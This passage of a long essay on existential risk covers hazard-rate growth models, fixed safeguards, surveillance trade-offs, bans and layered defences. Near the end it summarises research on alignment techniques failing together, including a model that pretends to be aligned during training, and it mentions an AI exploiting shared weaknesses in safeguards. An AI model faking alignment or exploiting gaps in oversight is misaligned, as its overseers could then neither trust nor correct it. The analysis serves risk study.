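Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, include that danger. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, with the rest given up for safety. The hazard rate is

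k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people reduce x. A planner chooses x to maximize welfare over time, and may care much less about the future than about the present. If technology grows exponentially and spending on safety has diminishing returns, civilization has a chance of lasting for ever when two conditions hold:

- β is larger than α. People can then lower the hazard rate by keeping consumption at its old level and spending everything they gain from new technology on safety.
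- γ is larger than 1. Extra consumption then loses its appeal quickly enough for people to choose sufficient safety.

If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow for the same reason as the slow path in the table. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero. A society can therefore follow the best policy by its own standards and still be certain to destroy itself.

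When both conditions hold, the hazard rate can rise while people are relatively poor and fall once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their illustration, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, γ is 1.5 and the hazard rate is now 0.1 per cent a year. The rate rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of lasting. In the long run, consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent a year while the hazard rate falls by 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 170 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

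The model supports Deutsch's view that stopping technological progress is dangerous. If technology stays at a level that carries some risk, the hazard rate stays above zero and ruin is eventually certain. A disaster that sent the world back to 1924 might lower the risk at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Faster growth helps only modestly. In the model's illustration, a sudden jump of ten years' progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

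The result is less clear if the danger comes from discovering technologies instead of having them, as in Bostrom's urn. Stopping discovery is then the safest choice. If people intend to make all the discoveries eventually, and each carries a fixed risk, the speed of discovery doesn't change the total risk unless policy changes too.

Faster technological growth can also be fatal if safeguards improve at a rate that doesn't depend on it. In one example, the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. The total risk is finite if technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, but infinite if it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, which makes survival impossible. Safeguards that depend on treaties and trust between governments may fit this example, because faster research does not necessarily bring them sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025)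 conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

Thorstad criticized a 2020 version, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption as the source of danger when most of the worry is about technology. The 2024 model includes technology directly in the hazard rate, but his other objections still apply. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Governments may also spend far too little on protection that benefits every country. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. The condition that β is larger than α is also an assumption about technologies nobody has invented. If someone discovered a weapon as simple as Bostrom's "easy nukes", giving up consumption might not reduce the risk much.

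### Where the fall in risk would come from

Deutsch expects growing knowledge to make civilization safer, while Bostrom and Ord put more trust in deliberate safeguards. On either view, civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. Deutsch rejects numerical estimates of such risks, but this requirement holds even if no one knows the numbers.

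A safeguard that stopped 99 of every 100 fatal errors would reduce a risk of one in six per century to one in 600. Civilization would then have a 98 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries, but only a 19 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. To do better, people would have to keep improving the safeguard, which would require new knowledge.

If technology advanced while safety policy stayed the same, Deutsch's argument implies that the hazard rate should tend to fall, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that it would rise. Surviving the first three centuries would do little to settle this disagreement. The chance of doing so is 58 per cent on the constant path, 63 per cent on the slow one and 73 per cent on the halving one, so it would be only weak evidence for any of the three.

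Researchers could learn more from smaller failures, such as laboratory escapes and false missile warnings. They could look for periods in which technology improved but rules and safety budgets did not, and check whether serious failures became rarer. They would have to count failures per year rather than per experiment, because if laboratories became ten times safer while their number grew a hundredfold, there would still be ten times as many failures each year. They could also compare countries that have the same science but different rules, which would help separate the effect of knowledge from that of safeguards.

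Spending provides another test. Jones found that health research grew from about 7 per cent of American research and development in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007, which is what we would expect if people care more about safety as they get richer. But people buy health care largely for themselves, while protection from extinction benefits everyone. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. If this broader total did not grow faster than the world economy, that would be evidence against their curve.

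Economists also disagree about γ. Jones cites two studies in which the value people place on their lives rose about twice as fast as their incomes, which suggests a γ of around 2. He also cites a review of many studies in which that value rose more slowly than income, which suggests a γ below 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilization could last if γ were around 2 but would certainly destroy itself if γ were below 1.

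## Whether safeguards against fatal errors must be fixed

A safeguard lowers the hazard rate only while people keep it up, perhaps through centuries in which nothing goes wrong. A fixed safeguard is one that people exempt from ordinary trial and error, so that nobody drops it merely to see what happens. In the village of Aneyoshi in northern Japan, for example, survivors of a 1933 tsunami carved a warning on a stone never to build houses below it. The villagers were still obeying it in 2011, when the next great tsunami stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Elsewhere on that coast, people had moved back to low ground.

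The argument for fixed safeguards starts from the fact that nobody survives an irrecoverable error, whereas the people who carved the stone had survived the mistake.

### The argument in steps

1. Some safeguards prevent errors that nobody would survive. People can't find out whether they need such a safeguard by dropping it, because if they do need it, nobody will be left to learn.
2. While people keep the safeguard, nothing happens, so a long safe record makes it look needless.
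3. Keeping it has a cost, and anyone who drops it gains an advantage over rivals who don't.
4. If people treat it like any other rule, somebody will therefore drop it sooner or later.
5. So people have to adopt the safeguard before they have any experience of the danger, and keep it whatever the record seems to show.

Dropping a safeguard is an even worse test than this suggests, because people learn very little when no disaster follows. Suppose they think a safeguard is as likely to be useless as necessary, and that each breach of a necessary one has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization. After ten harmless breaches, they should still think there is a 37 per cent chance that the safeguard is necessary. Beforehand, they should have put the risk that ten breaches would end civilization at 20 per cent.

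People can sometimes limit the damage an error would do. Ćirković points out that settlements in space would let researchers test risky technologies far from civilization, though he does not expect such settlements soon. Until then, researchers have nowhere safe to test a germ or a machine that can spread across the Earth.

A record without incidents is most misleading when the safeguard is to avoid doing something. When sensors exposed the false missile alarm of 1979, everyone involved could see why the sensors were needed. If nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, no near miss will remind people why they should not be made. People can forget even a familiar danger. In the 1970s few British parents had seen a serious case of whooping cough, and after a scare about the vaccine's safety the share of children vaccinated fell from about 80 per cent to about 30. Epidemics with more than 100,000 cases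 followed, and parents went back to the vaccine. Trial and error restored that safeguard, but only because most of the people who had to change their minds survived the epidemics.

Rivals gain by dropping safeguards against some dangers, but not against others. A country that made mirror bacteria, for example, would endanger itself. Cremer and Kemp describe a case in which governments gave up a weapon. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty banned hostile changes to the weather and seems to have curtailed further research. But weather weapons had never won a war, so governments gave up little. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. As Deutsch told Walker about limits on research, "the bad guys have no such restrictions".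 If only careful people follow a rule, careless people will do the dangerous work. This is a reason to add inspection and enforcement, which a rule can lack even if it is hard to repeal.

Bostrom (2019) gives the best support for adopting safeguards in advance. He expects the public to back drastic measures after a few cities have been destroyed, but says that without such evidence people may never be willing to act. He adds that everyone could need the protection before everyone sees the danger, because some people will deny the danger and explaining it in public might spread the means of causing it.

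These points are good reasons to adopt a safeguard early and not to drop it as an experiment, but they do not show that people should keep it regardless of what they learn.

### Changing a rule without breaking it

The main reply is that people can improve a rule by argument while still obeying it. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that matched the level of containment to the expected danger. The American government issued strict guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as researchers tested some of the feared outcomes inside secure laboratories. Scientists were able to learn that the pause was broader than necessary without defying it.

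This is Popper's idea of letting theories die in our place, applied to rules. The process can be slow. Deutsch told Walker that people rarely change their minds during a debate, but that opinions can shift greatly over a generation, because people change the reasons they give for their behaviour before they change the behaviour. This slowness is a drawback when a rule is harmful, but it is partly a merit when repealing a rule by mistake would be fatal.

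Homer's Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship was past. He knew that his judgement would be unreliable while he could hear the song. The crew could still have untied him if they had found that the island was deserted. A safeguard against fatal errors likewise needs to resist temptation but stay open to revision for good reasons. If people rule out changing it for any reason, they can never correct it, even if they adopted it because of an arithmetical error.

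In practice the two are hard to separate, because people who want to drop a safeguard nearly always have reasons to offer, as did the managers who overruled the engineers before the *Challenger* launch. Societies therefore rely on procedure. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A well-argued amendment can still pass, but a passing enthusiasm usually fades before the process is complete. A country could similarly require a long delay before anyone lifts a ban on a dangerous technology, and leave the decision to people who would not profit from it.

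Frequent reviews are still dangerous. If each one has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly abolishing a necessary safeguard, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred reviews will do so. It would be better to reopen the question when somebody produces new evidence than to hold a vote every year. A safeguard that nobody may reconsider avoids this risk, but people could not remove it if the danger turned out to be imaginary or the safeguard harmful.

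### Permanent functions and permanent means

People may need to guard against a danger permanently, but they can change how they do it. Vaccination was the main protection against smallpox for most of two centuries. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. Once health workers had eradicated the disease in the late 1970s, routine vaccination would have killed people for almost no benefit, and governments stopped it. They kept guarding against smallpox in other ways. Only two laboratories officially hold the virus, and international inspectors visit both.

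If governments had made vaccination a permanent duty, they would have confused the means of protection with its purpose. The villagers of Aneyoshi could make a similar mistake if they assumed that the height marked by their stone would always be safe, since a larger wave could pass it.

Bostrom's argument for strong policing and global governance also defends a function. He says it supports only the ability to stop actions that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and to settle disputes between states when failure would devastate civilization. It does not justify a world authority over trade or taxes. Even surveillance need not be permanent. If cheap vaccines or protective equipment made an engineered germ harmless, people could keep guarding against it without surveillance.

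Replacing one safeguard with another creates a dangerous interval, so people should keep the old one until they have good evidence that the new one works. Some safeguards are very difficult to replace. For example, governments that cooled the planet with particles in the atmosphere could not safely stop until they had dealt with the warming those particles were masking. If two safeguards are equally effective, people should prefer the one they could give up without disaster.

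### Deutsch's rule about the means of correction

Deutsch suggests a safeguard for error correction in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he asks whether people have a single basic moral duty, "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes", from which the rest of morality can be derived. The question, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, comes from chapter 10, an imagined conversation between Socrates and the god Hermes. According to Hall (2019), in *Ep 20* of a podcast series on the book, Hermes uses Socrates' own method of questioning to draw Popper's theory of knowledge out of him. Hall has since turned Deutsch's question into a command, "Do not destroy the means of error correction", and calls it a new basis for morality.

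The rule already fits the definition of a fixed safeguard. People who keep it can change it if they later decide it was mistaken, but those who break it may be unable to discover their mistake, so nobody can sensibly break it as an experiment. The rule also specifies a function but not the means, so something better might replace any of the elections, courts, laboratories and free press that now help people correct mistakes. Deutsch can still treat the rule as a conjecture, as he treats every other idea, because people can argue against it without destroying anything. A follower of Popper therefore has a reason to accept at least one fixed safeguard.

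Germany's 1949 constitution contains a stricter version. It bars parliament from abolishing democracy by amendment, however large the majority, because the Nazis had used parliament to end parliamentary government in 1933.

Deutsch's suggestion that this is the only moral imperative is much harder to defend, because a ruler could torment a few people while leaving everybody else free to correct mistakes. A commenter on *Book Review* replies that the rule applies to individuals as well as to institutions and nations, so cutting off one person's ability to create knowledge is wrong too. That would cover murder and torture, but it doesn't clearly cover cruelty to an animal that creates no knowledge. To prevent irrecoverable errors, however, the rule only has to outweigh ordinary advantages, even if it isn't the whole of morality.

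The rule clearly forbids wiping out humanity, abolishing elections for good or killing everyone who criticizes the government. How it applies to risks is much less clear. Someone who starts an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone will probably destroy nothing. If the rule forbids only certain destruction, it allows this experiment and a hundred more like it. If it forbids any chance of destruction, it rules out every course of action, which is also the defect of Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity. People still have to decide how much risk to allow.

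The rule's wording also does not cover neglect. A society that never builds an asteroid defence does not itself destroy the means of correcting mistakes, though an asteroid may, and Deutsch certainly wants people to build such a defence. The rule does not settle his dispute with Bostrom either. Both could accept it and still disagree about surveillance, which Bostrom could support to prevent extinction and Deutsch could oppose to prevent tyranny. But both would then be judging dangers and safeguards by whether people could still find and fix their mistakes.

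### When the safeguard is the fatal error

By that standard, a safeguard can be an irrecoverable error. Bostrom admits that better tools of social control could help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion, and that people who believe everything they say is on the record may stop saying anything unusual. Such self-censorship would damage error correction even under a well-meaning government, because most corrections begin with somebody saying something unusual.

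Some critics of a world surveillance state argue that a government charged with guarding humanity for centuries would first have to secure its own power. Such a government, they say, would have reason to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might make others rich or strong, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. No such institution has ever existed, so these are predictions, but existing governments have done each of these things.

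Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", governments' habit of using emergencies to strengthen their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and Cremer and Kemp trace much of today's American surveillance network to it. They also cite a study which found that governments that used more emergency powers during natural disasters had more deaths, even after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. That could be partly because governments use such powers when things are going badly in ways the study didn't measure. Nuclear weapons also changed American government, because the president can order their use alone. Richard Nixon boasted that one telephone call from his office could kill seventy million people within twenty-five minutes.

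These examples show that emergency powers spread and persist, but not that they are permanent. Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, and two years later Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. That correction was partial, and it depended on an employee who could copy secret files unobserved, journalists who could publish them and legislators who could change the law. The system Bostrom imagines, in which everybody wears a camera, would have exposed the employee before the files reached journalists.

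Repression might also increase the danger that justified it. Ćirković worries about a vicious circle in which tyranny radicalizes people and governments respond to the new radicals with still more surveillance. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed several cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He doesn't conclude that this would increase the danger, but some of those innocent people, or their children, might come to hate the civilization that imprisoned them.

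Suppose surveillance stops 90 per cent of would-be destroyers but makes them five times as numerous. Half as many get through as before, so the policy looks like a success. But if the system breaks down, five times as many could get through as before surveillance began. Like the particles that mask warming, this kind of surveillance would become more dangerous to switch off the longer it ran.

Ćirković nevertheless defends Bostrom against critics who accuse him of favouring totalitarianism in general. He reads Bostrom as proposing measures that increase the potential for tyranny only in proportion to the size of the threat, and that might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world. This reading is fair to Bostrom's text. In a real surveillance state, however, the officials who ran the system would also assess the threat, and they would rarely benefit from reporting that it had shrunk.

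Even without tyranny, a ban can do fatal harm if it blocks knowledge that people need for protection. Deutsch told Walker that Carl Sagan had opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids because somebody could misuse them. Deutsch thinks this was a mistake. A ban for a few decades would probably do no harm, since a large impact in that time is very unlikely on current estimates, but a permanent ban would leave people exposed to every future large impact. The breadth of a ban also matters. A ban on making living mirror bacteria could still allow research on single mirror molecules. Banning the whole subject would be simpler to enforce but would block far more useful knowledge.

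The broadest ban would stop technological development altogether, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe because the stagnation would be permanent. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing proof that people could not survive with present technology and better use of resources. They don't see why a society that wants protection from asteroids and volcanoes must also accept every dangerous invention. They also argue that if nobody can stop the development of dangerous technologies, humanity is already locked in and has lost control of its future. Both sides have a point, since each objects to a course that could not be reversed. Stopping some or all research is reversible if a society can start again, but a society that cannot restart research, or cannot stop it, has lost part of its ability to correct its mistakes.

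### Safeguards that people can still correct

Nielsen used to think that people should restrict only plainly harmful uses of science, such as leaded petrol, and leave the underlying research alone. He now doubts that this principle should hold forever. He wants a replacement that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and suggests that researchers try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms and privacy at least as good as people have today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible.

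Nielsen is encouraged that so little care has gone into existing surveillance systems, because this leaves designers many obvious improvements to try. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely shared the work among groups with different motives. He also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done relatively little harm with the information. But Apple has competitors, courts can fine it, and newspapers can embarrass it. Its restraint may be due more to those checks than to the nature of surveillance, and a world system would have to reproduce them without any outsiders. Nielsen offers only a sketch, and calls for extensive further work.

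Cremer and Kemp look to democracy as the fail-safe. They want citizens' assemblies to examine proposals for reducing existential risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them, because those citizens would bear both the danger and the burden of the remedy. They cite findings that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. Voters can still make terrible choices, and they cannot openly debate a danger if describing it would teach people how to cause it. But citizens who approved a safeguard could usually withdraw their approval later, unlike an autocrat's subjects.

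### Comparing a wrongly kept ban with a wrongly lifted one

Defenders of caution usually argue that people who wrongly lift a ban may lose everything, while those who wrongly keep one lose only some benefits until they notice the mistake and lift it. This argument fails in some cases.

Suppose civilization will last another 1,000 years, each worth 10 units, for a total of 10,000. A banned line of research would add 1 unit a year. There is a 5 per cent chance that lifting the ban would end civilization at once, and a review in twenty years' time will settle whether the danger is real. The expected values are

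lifting now: 0.95 × 11,000 = 10,450

keeping and reviewing: (0.95 × 10,980) + (0.05 × 10,000) = 10,931

Keeping the ban is clearly better. Lifting it at once is justified only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Lift the ban now | 10,450 |
| Keep it and review it in twenty years | 10,931 |
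| Keep it, though the research would have prevented a fatal plague | about 10,300 |
| Keep it in a form that nobody can ever lift | 10,000 |
| Keep it by means that have a 10 per cent chance of causing permanent tyranny | about 9,940 |

The plague has a 0.3 per cent chance of striking in each of the twenty years before another defence is ready. That risk is enough to make keeping the ban the worse choice, because both mistakes can now be fatal. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, keeping the ban would be worth about 10,700 and would still be the better choice.

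If nobody can ever lift the ban, people lose the benefits of the research for all 1,000 years. But life without the research is still worth living, so keeping the ban is the better choice unless it is more likely than not to become permanent.

Under the tyranny, each year is worth only 1 unit. If enforcement has about a 5 per cent chance of leading to such a regime, that risk cancels the whole advantage of keeping the ban. That probability is close to the chance of disaster the ban was meant to prevent, because in this example a permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction. Anyone who proposes to enforce a ban by mass surveillance therefore has to estimate the risk of tyranny as carefully as the risk from the technology.

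The asymmetry can also weaken because a ban can be lifted in part. If biologists are allowed to study mirror molecules but not to build a mirror cell, they can learn more about the danger before anybody takes a step that might be irreversible. This works only if they can recognize that step in advance, and the biologists who discussed a "red line" at the mirror ribosome disagreed about where the line was.

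## How many safeguards are needed

A ban on building mirror cells would guard against only one of the many dangers a civilization must deal with if it is to last. People who have studied the problem disagree about how many safeguards are needed. Some would add none and rely on faster discovery. Others want one general rule, a list of bans, strong global policing, or several layers of defence.

### No new safeguards, or a single rule

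Deutsch comes closest to answering "none", apart from his rule against destroying the means of correcting mistakes. He expects faster discovery to protect people even from dangers nobody has foreseen, but that requires people to gain the necessary knowledge before the danger arrives, which no one can guarantee.

Relying on discovery also gives some people power over others. Nielsen points out that many people answer every technological danger with more technology, such as missile shields against nuclear weapons or vaccines that can be made almost instantly. Each answer shifts power from everyone else to those who can build the technology. He is uneasy about this, although he often thinks the same way himself.

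A single rule is easy to remember and can apply to dangers nobody has imagined, but people still have to work out what it requires. For example, Bostrom concludes from his principle of differential technological development that researchers should not work on biological weapons, or on ways of altering the climate that one person could use alone. He also concludes that they should think twice before improving machines that make DNA, and should speed up methods for detecting secret weapons programmes. Each conclusion is a separate judgement about a technology, and someone could accept the principle but dispute all of them. A civilization with one rule would still need many people to apply it, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

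### A short list of bans

A specific ban is easier to apply, because a laboratory can usually tell whether it is obeying one, and other science can continue as before. But bans are enough only if people can identify all the dangers. If the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers stayed at Ord's figure of 1 in 30 per century, and bans and other measures worked perfectly against every danger he could name, civilization would still have only a 71 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. Liu, Lauta and Maas warn in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024) that policymakers who blocked only the known routes to disaster might have a "false sense of security".

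Other narrow measures have gaps too. Secrecy, for instance, can fail because somebody objects to it on principle. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how hydrogen bombs work, despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment avoid public scrutiny.

The 1972 treaty against biological weapons forbids countries to make or keep any germ or toxin in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. Because it does not list particular germs, it applies even to weapons nobody has invented. More than 180 countries have joined. But the ban could not expose the secret Soviet programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's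 responsibility only in 1992. Diplomats spent years drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. President Trump promised in September 2025 to lead an effort to enforce the treaty with the help of AI, but the treaty still had no inspectorate in 2026.

Screening of DNA orders works at an earlier stage. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. Since 2009, many of the largest of these companies have voluntarily checked customers and compared their orders with known dangerous sequences. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and they reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had supplied them. The same year, the US government decided to require researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise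 or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Bostrom had suggested a stricter arrangement, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone and nobody can buy a machine to make it at home.

In the newest proposal, from September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but they left the choice of lines to governments. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement.

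| Ban | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons treaty | Any germ or toxin that a member state makes for hostile use | Accidents in peaceful research, secret programmes, countries that have not joined |
| DNA screening | Orders that match known dangerous sequences | Unfamiliar sequences, companies that do not screen, DNA that people make on their own machines |
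| AI red lines (proposed) | Uses and behaviours that governments agree to name | Dangers nobody has named, abilities that tests fail to detect, countries that refuse to sign |

Two bans can miss the same danger. Suppose a peaceful laboratory accidentally made a human virus as deadly to people as the Australian mousepox virus was to mice. The laboratory would not have broken the treaty, because it had no hostile purpose, and screening might not have stopped the order if the dangerous sequence was unfamiliar. The gaps in the bans matter as much as the number of bans, and anyone adding bans to cover those gaps will again need to know which dangers to look for.

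### Two general capacities

Bostrom supports many of these narrower measures but says they cover only "special subsets of scenarios" and may not last. For general protection he looks to preventive policing and global governance, which don't require knowing in advance what the weapon will be. He thinks the two together would stabilize the world against most of the vulnerabilities he describes.

The police and the world authority would do little about a disaster that nobody expects. If a physics experiment had a hidden flaw that could destroy the planet, and everybody thought it safe, both would let it go ahead. They would not stop an asteroid either, unless someone also built a way to deflect it. A misaligned AI might even control the systems that the police relied on.

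Each capacity might also have no backup. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". To make surveillance harder to abuse, he suggests a system that works only when several independent bodies give permission and that shows officials only the information they need. These limits would help against a corrupt official, but any one of those bodies could cause a fatal delay.

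He also tells people who fear totalitarianism that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build during a crisis. This reply is reasonable if such a crisis is likely, but otherwise people would have accepted the risk of tyranny for nothing.

### What is being counted

People disagree about how many safeguards are needed partly because they count different things. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all starve people by darkening the sky, while an engineered plague would infect them. Someone who counts causes will want four safeguards against these dangers, while someone who counts the ways they harm people may want two.

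Counting pathways can reveal a useful safeguard that counting causes would hide, such as a way of producing food without sunlight. Avin and colleagues conclude that policies on alternative foods may deserve more attention than they seem to when people consider each disaster separately. Food supplies would not save the people in a bombed city, however, and Avin and colleagues add that their conclusion is no reason to give up on nuclear disarmament or asteroid deflection.

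Counting safeguards by function can give a third answer. The three functions are preventing a disaster, stopping it from spreading, and helping humanity survive it. The count stays at three if a fifth danger appears, but that danger may need entirely new equipment and laws for each function. Someone who wants three safeguards and someone who wants fifty may therefore be recommending the same things. A low count is informative only if one mechanism protects against many dangers, as a store of food does.

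### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, develop the scheme with three functions. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, which is a narrower meaning than Wildavsky gave the word. The probability that a danger causes extinction is

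p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

A faulty warning system might start a nuclear war. Better sensors could prevent the false alarm. If missiles were launched anyway, leaders might stop the exchange before it became global. If smoke then darkened the sky, people could survive on food produced without sunlight. A danger causes extinction only if all three defences fail.

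If c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Reducing e by one percentage point halves that chance, while reducing g by one point barely changes it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three numbers is easiest to halve. Each defence has only so many easy improvements, so a large budget usually does the most good when divided among all three. With a small budget, it may be better to strengthen only one.

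Some dangers leave fewer than three useful defences. A large asteroid does global damage at once, leaving little chance to respond, so money is better spent on deflecting it and on surviving the impact. A disease may miss submarine crews and isolated communities, but an AI or a terrorist group trying to kill everyone could look for the survivors. If such an opponent had a 90 per cent chance of getting past response and the same chance of getting past resilience, those two defences together would lower the risk by only about a fifth, so nearly all the protection would have to come from prevention.

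The scheme also protects only against extinction. Shelters and food stores would do nothing to end a permanent tyranny, and a government that controlled the food might find it easier to stay in power. Preventing lock-in requires its own defences, such as courts, a free press and countries that remain independent of one another.

### When the layers fail together

Several weak defences can be much better than one strong one. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, they let through

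0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one case in 1,000. A single layer would have to be a hundred times more reliable to do as well. But suppose the three also share a weakness that defeats all of them one time in 100. The share they let through is then

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as much. If one potentially fatal danger arose each century, a civilization would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries with the independent layers, but only about a 33 per cent chance with the shared weakness.

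As the table shows, adding more layers of the same kind barely helps here. Finding the shared weakness, or adding one layer without it, helps more.

| Arrangement | Share of dangers let through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 1.1% |
| Ten layers with the same shared weakness | 1.0% |
| Three layers, with the shared weakness half as common | 0.6% |
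| Three layers with a shared weakness, and a fourth without it | 0.11% |

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had several layers of protection when an earthquake struck in March 2011. According to *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article from the United Nations' nuclear agency, the reactors withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami that followed bypassed several of those layers at once. It flooded the diesel generators that provided emergency power and some of the backup batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted. Another generator in the same low place would probably have flooded too. One that was higher up and did not need seawater for cooling kept running and helped save two other reactors.

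The layers also shared a human weakness. Avin and colleagues note that the authorities who supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A speaker at an IAEA meeting concluded that a failure of institutions can defeat all the technical layers together, and proposed layers of independent checks on the institutions too. A civilization with separate safeguards against germs, AI and nuclear war could still lose them all if one government decided what counted as a danger.

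AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker AI. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. In one of these, a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. In another, which threatens six of the seven techniques, a model behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations.

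A different pair of techniques looks more promising. In one, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In the other, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. These two clearly share only one of the seven weaknesses, the danger of wrong lessons. Nobody knows yet whether debate works well in practice. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reached their ratings largely by argument, without measuring how often the techniques fail together. They also left out monitoring and other controls that might still work if alignment failed, so a developer who used those could be safer than the comparison suggests.

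Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the ones already in use. Suppose an existing layer fails one time in ten. Adding a second layer that fails one time in twenty, but always on cases the first also misses, reduces the combined failure rate to one in twenty. Adding one that fails one time in five, but independently of the first, reduces it to one in fifty.

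A shared weakness is even more dangerous against an intelligent opponent, because a terrorist or an AI that knows about it can wait for the right moment to exploit it.

### What another safeguard costs

Each new safeguard can stop harmless things along with harmful ones. Suppose scientists propose 10,000 projects, ten of which would end civilization. Every project needs approval from one or more review boards. Each board misses one dangerous project in ten and blocks one harmless project in twenty, and the boards err independently.

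| Review boards | Chance that a fatal project goes ahead | Harmless projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 500 |
| 2 | 10% | 970 |
| 3 | 1% | 1,420 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1,850 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2,260 |

The second board is clearly worth having, because it reduces the chance of disaster by 55 percentage points, although it blocks about 470 more harmless projects. The fifth blocks almost as many and reduces the chance of disaster by less than a tenth of a point. It might still be worthwhile if the disaster would be extinction, but one of the blocked projects could have been a vaccine or an asteroid defence. If all the boards also shared a weakness that let through one dangerous project in 100, going from three boards to five would lower the chance of disaster only from about 10.5 to 9.6 per cent.

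New safeguards can also give somebody power to abuse, or make a different danger worse. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance that can catch people engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It might also reveal where countries hide the nuclear forces they would need to retaliate, which would make a first strike more tempting. Anyone who counted this surveillance as a safeguard against pandemics would also have to count the risks of tyranny and war it adds.

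Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, although they could also hinder attackers' movements. In 1977, after a bomb exploded at an airport in the Canary Islands, officials diverted flights to nearby Tenerife. The diverted planes blocked the usual taxiways, so others had to taxi on the runway to reach their starting positions, and two jumbo jets collided there in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The diversion was a sensible precaution, but it removed another safeguard, the usual separation of taxiing planes from those taking off.

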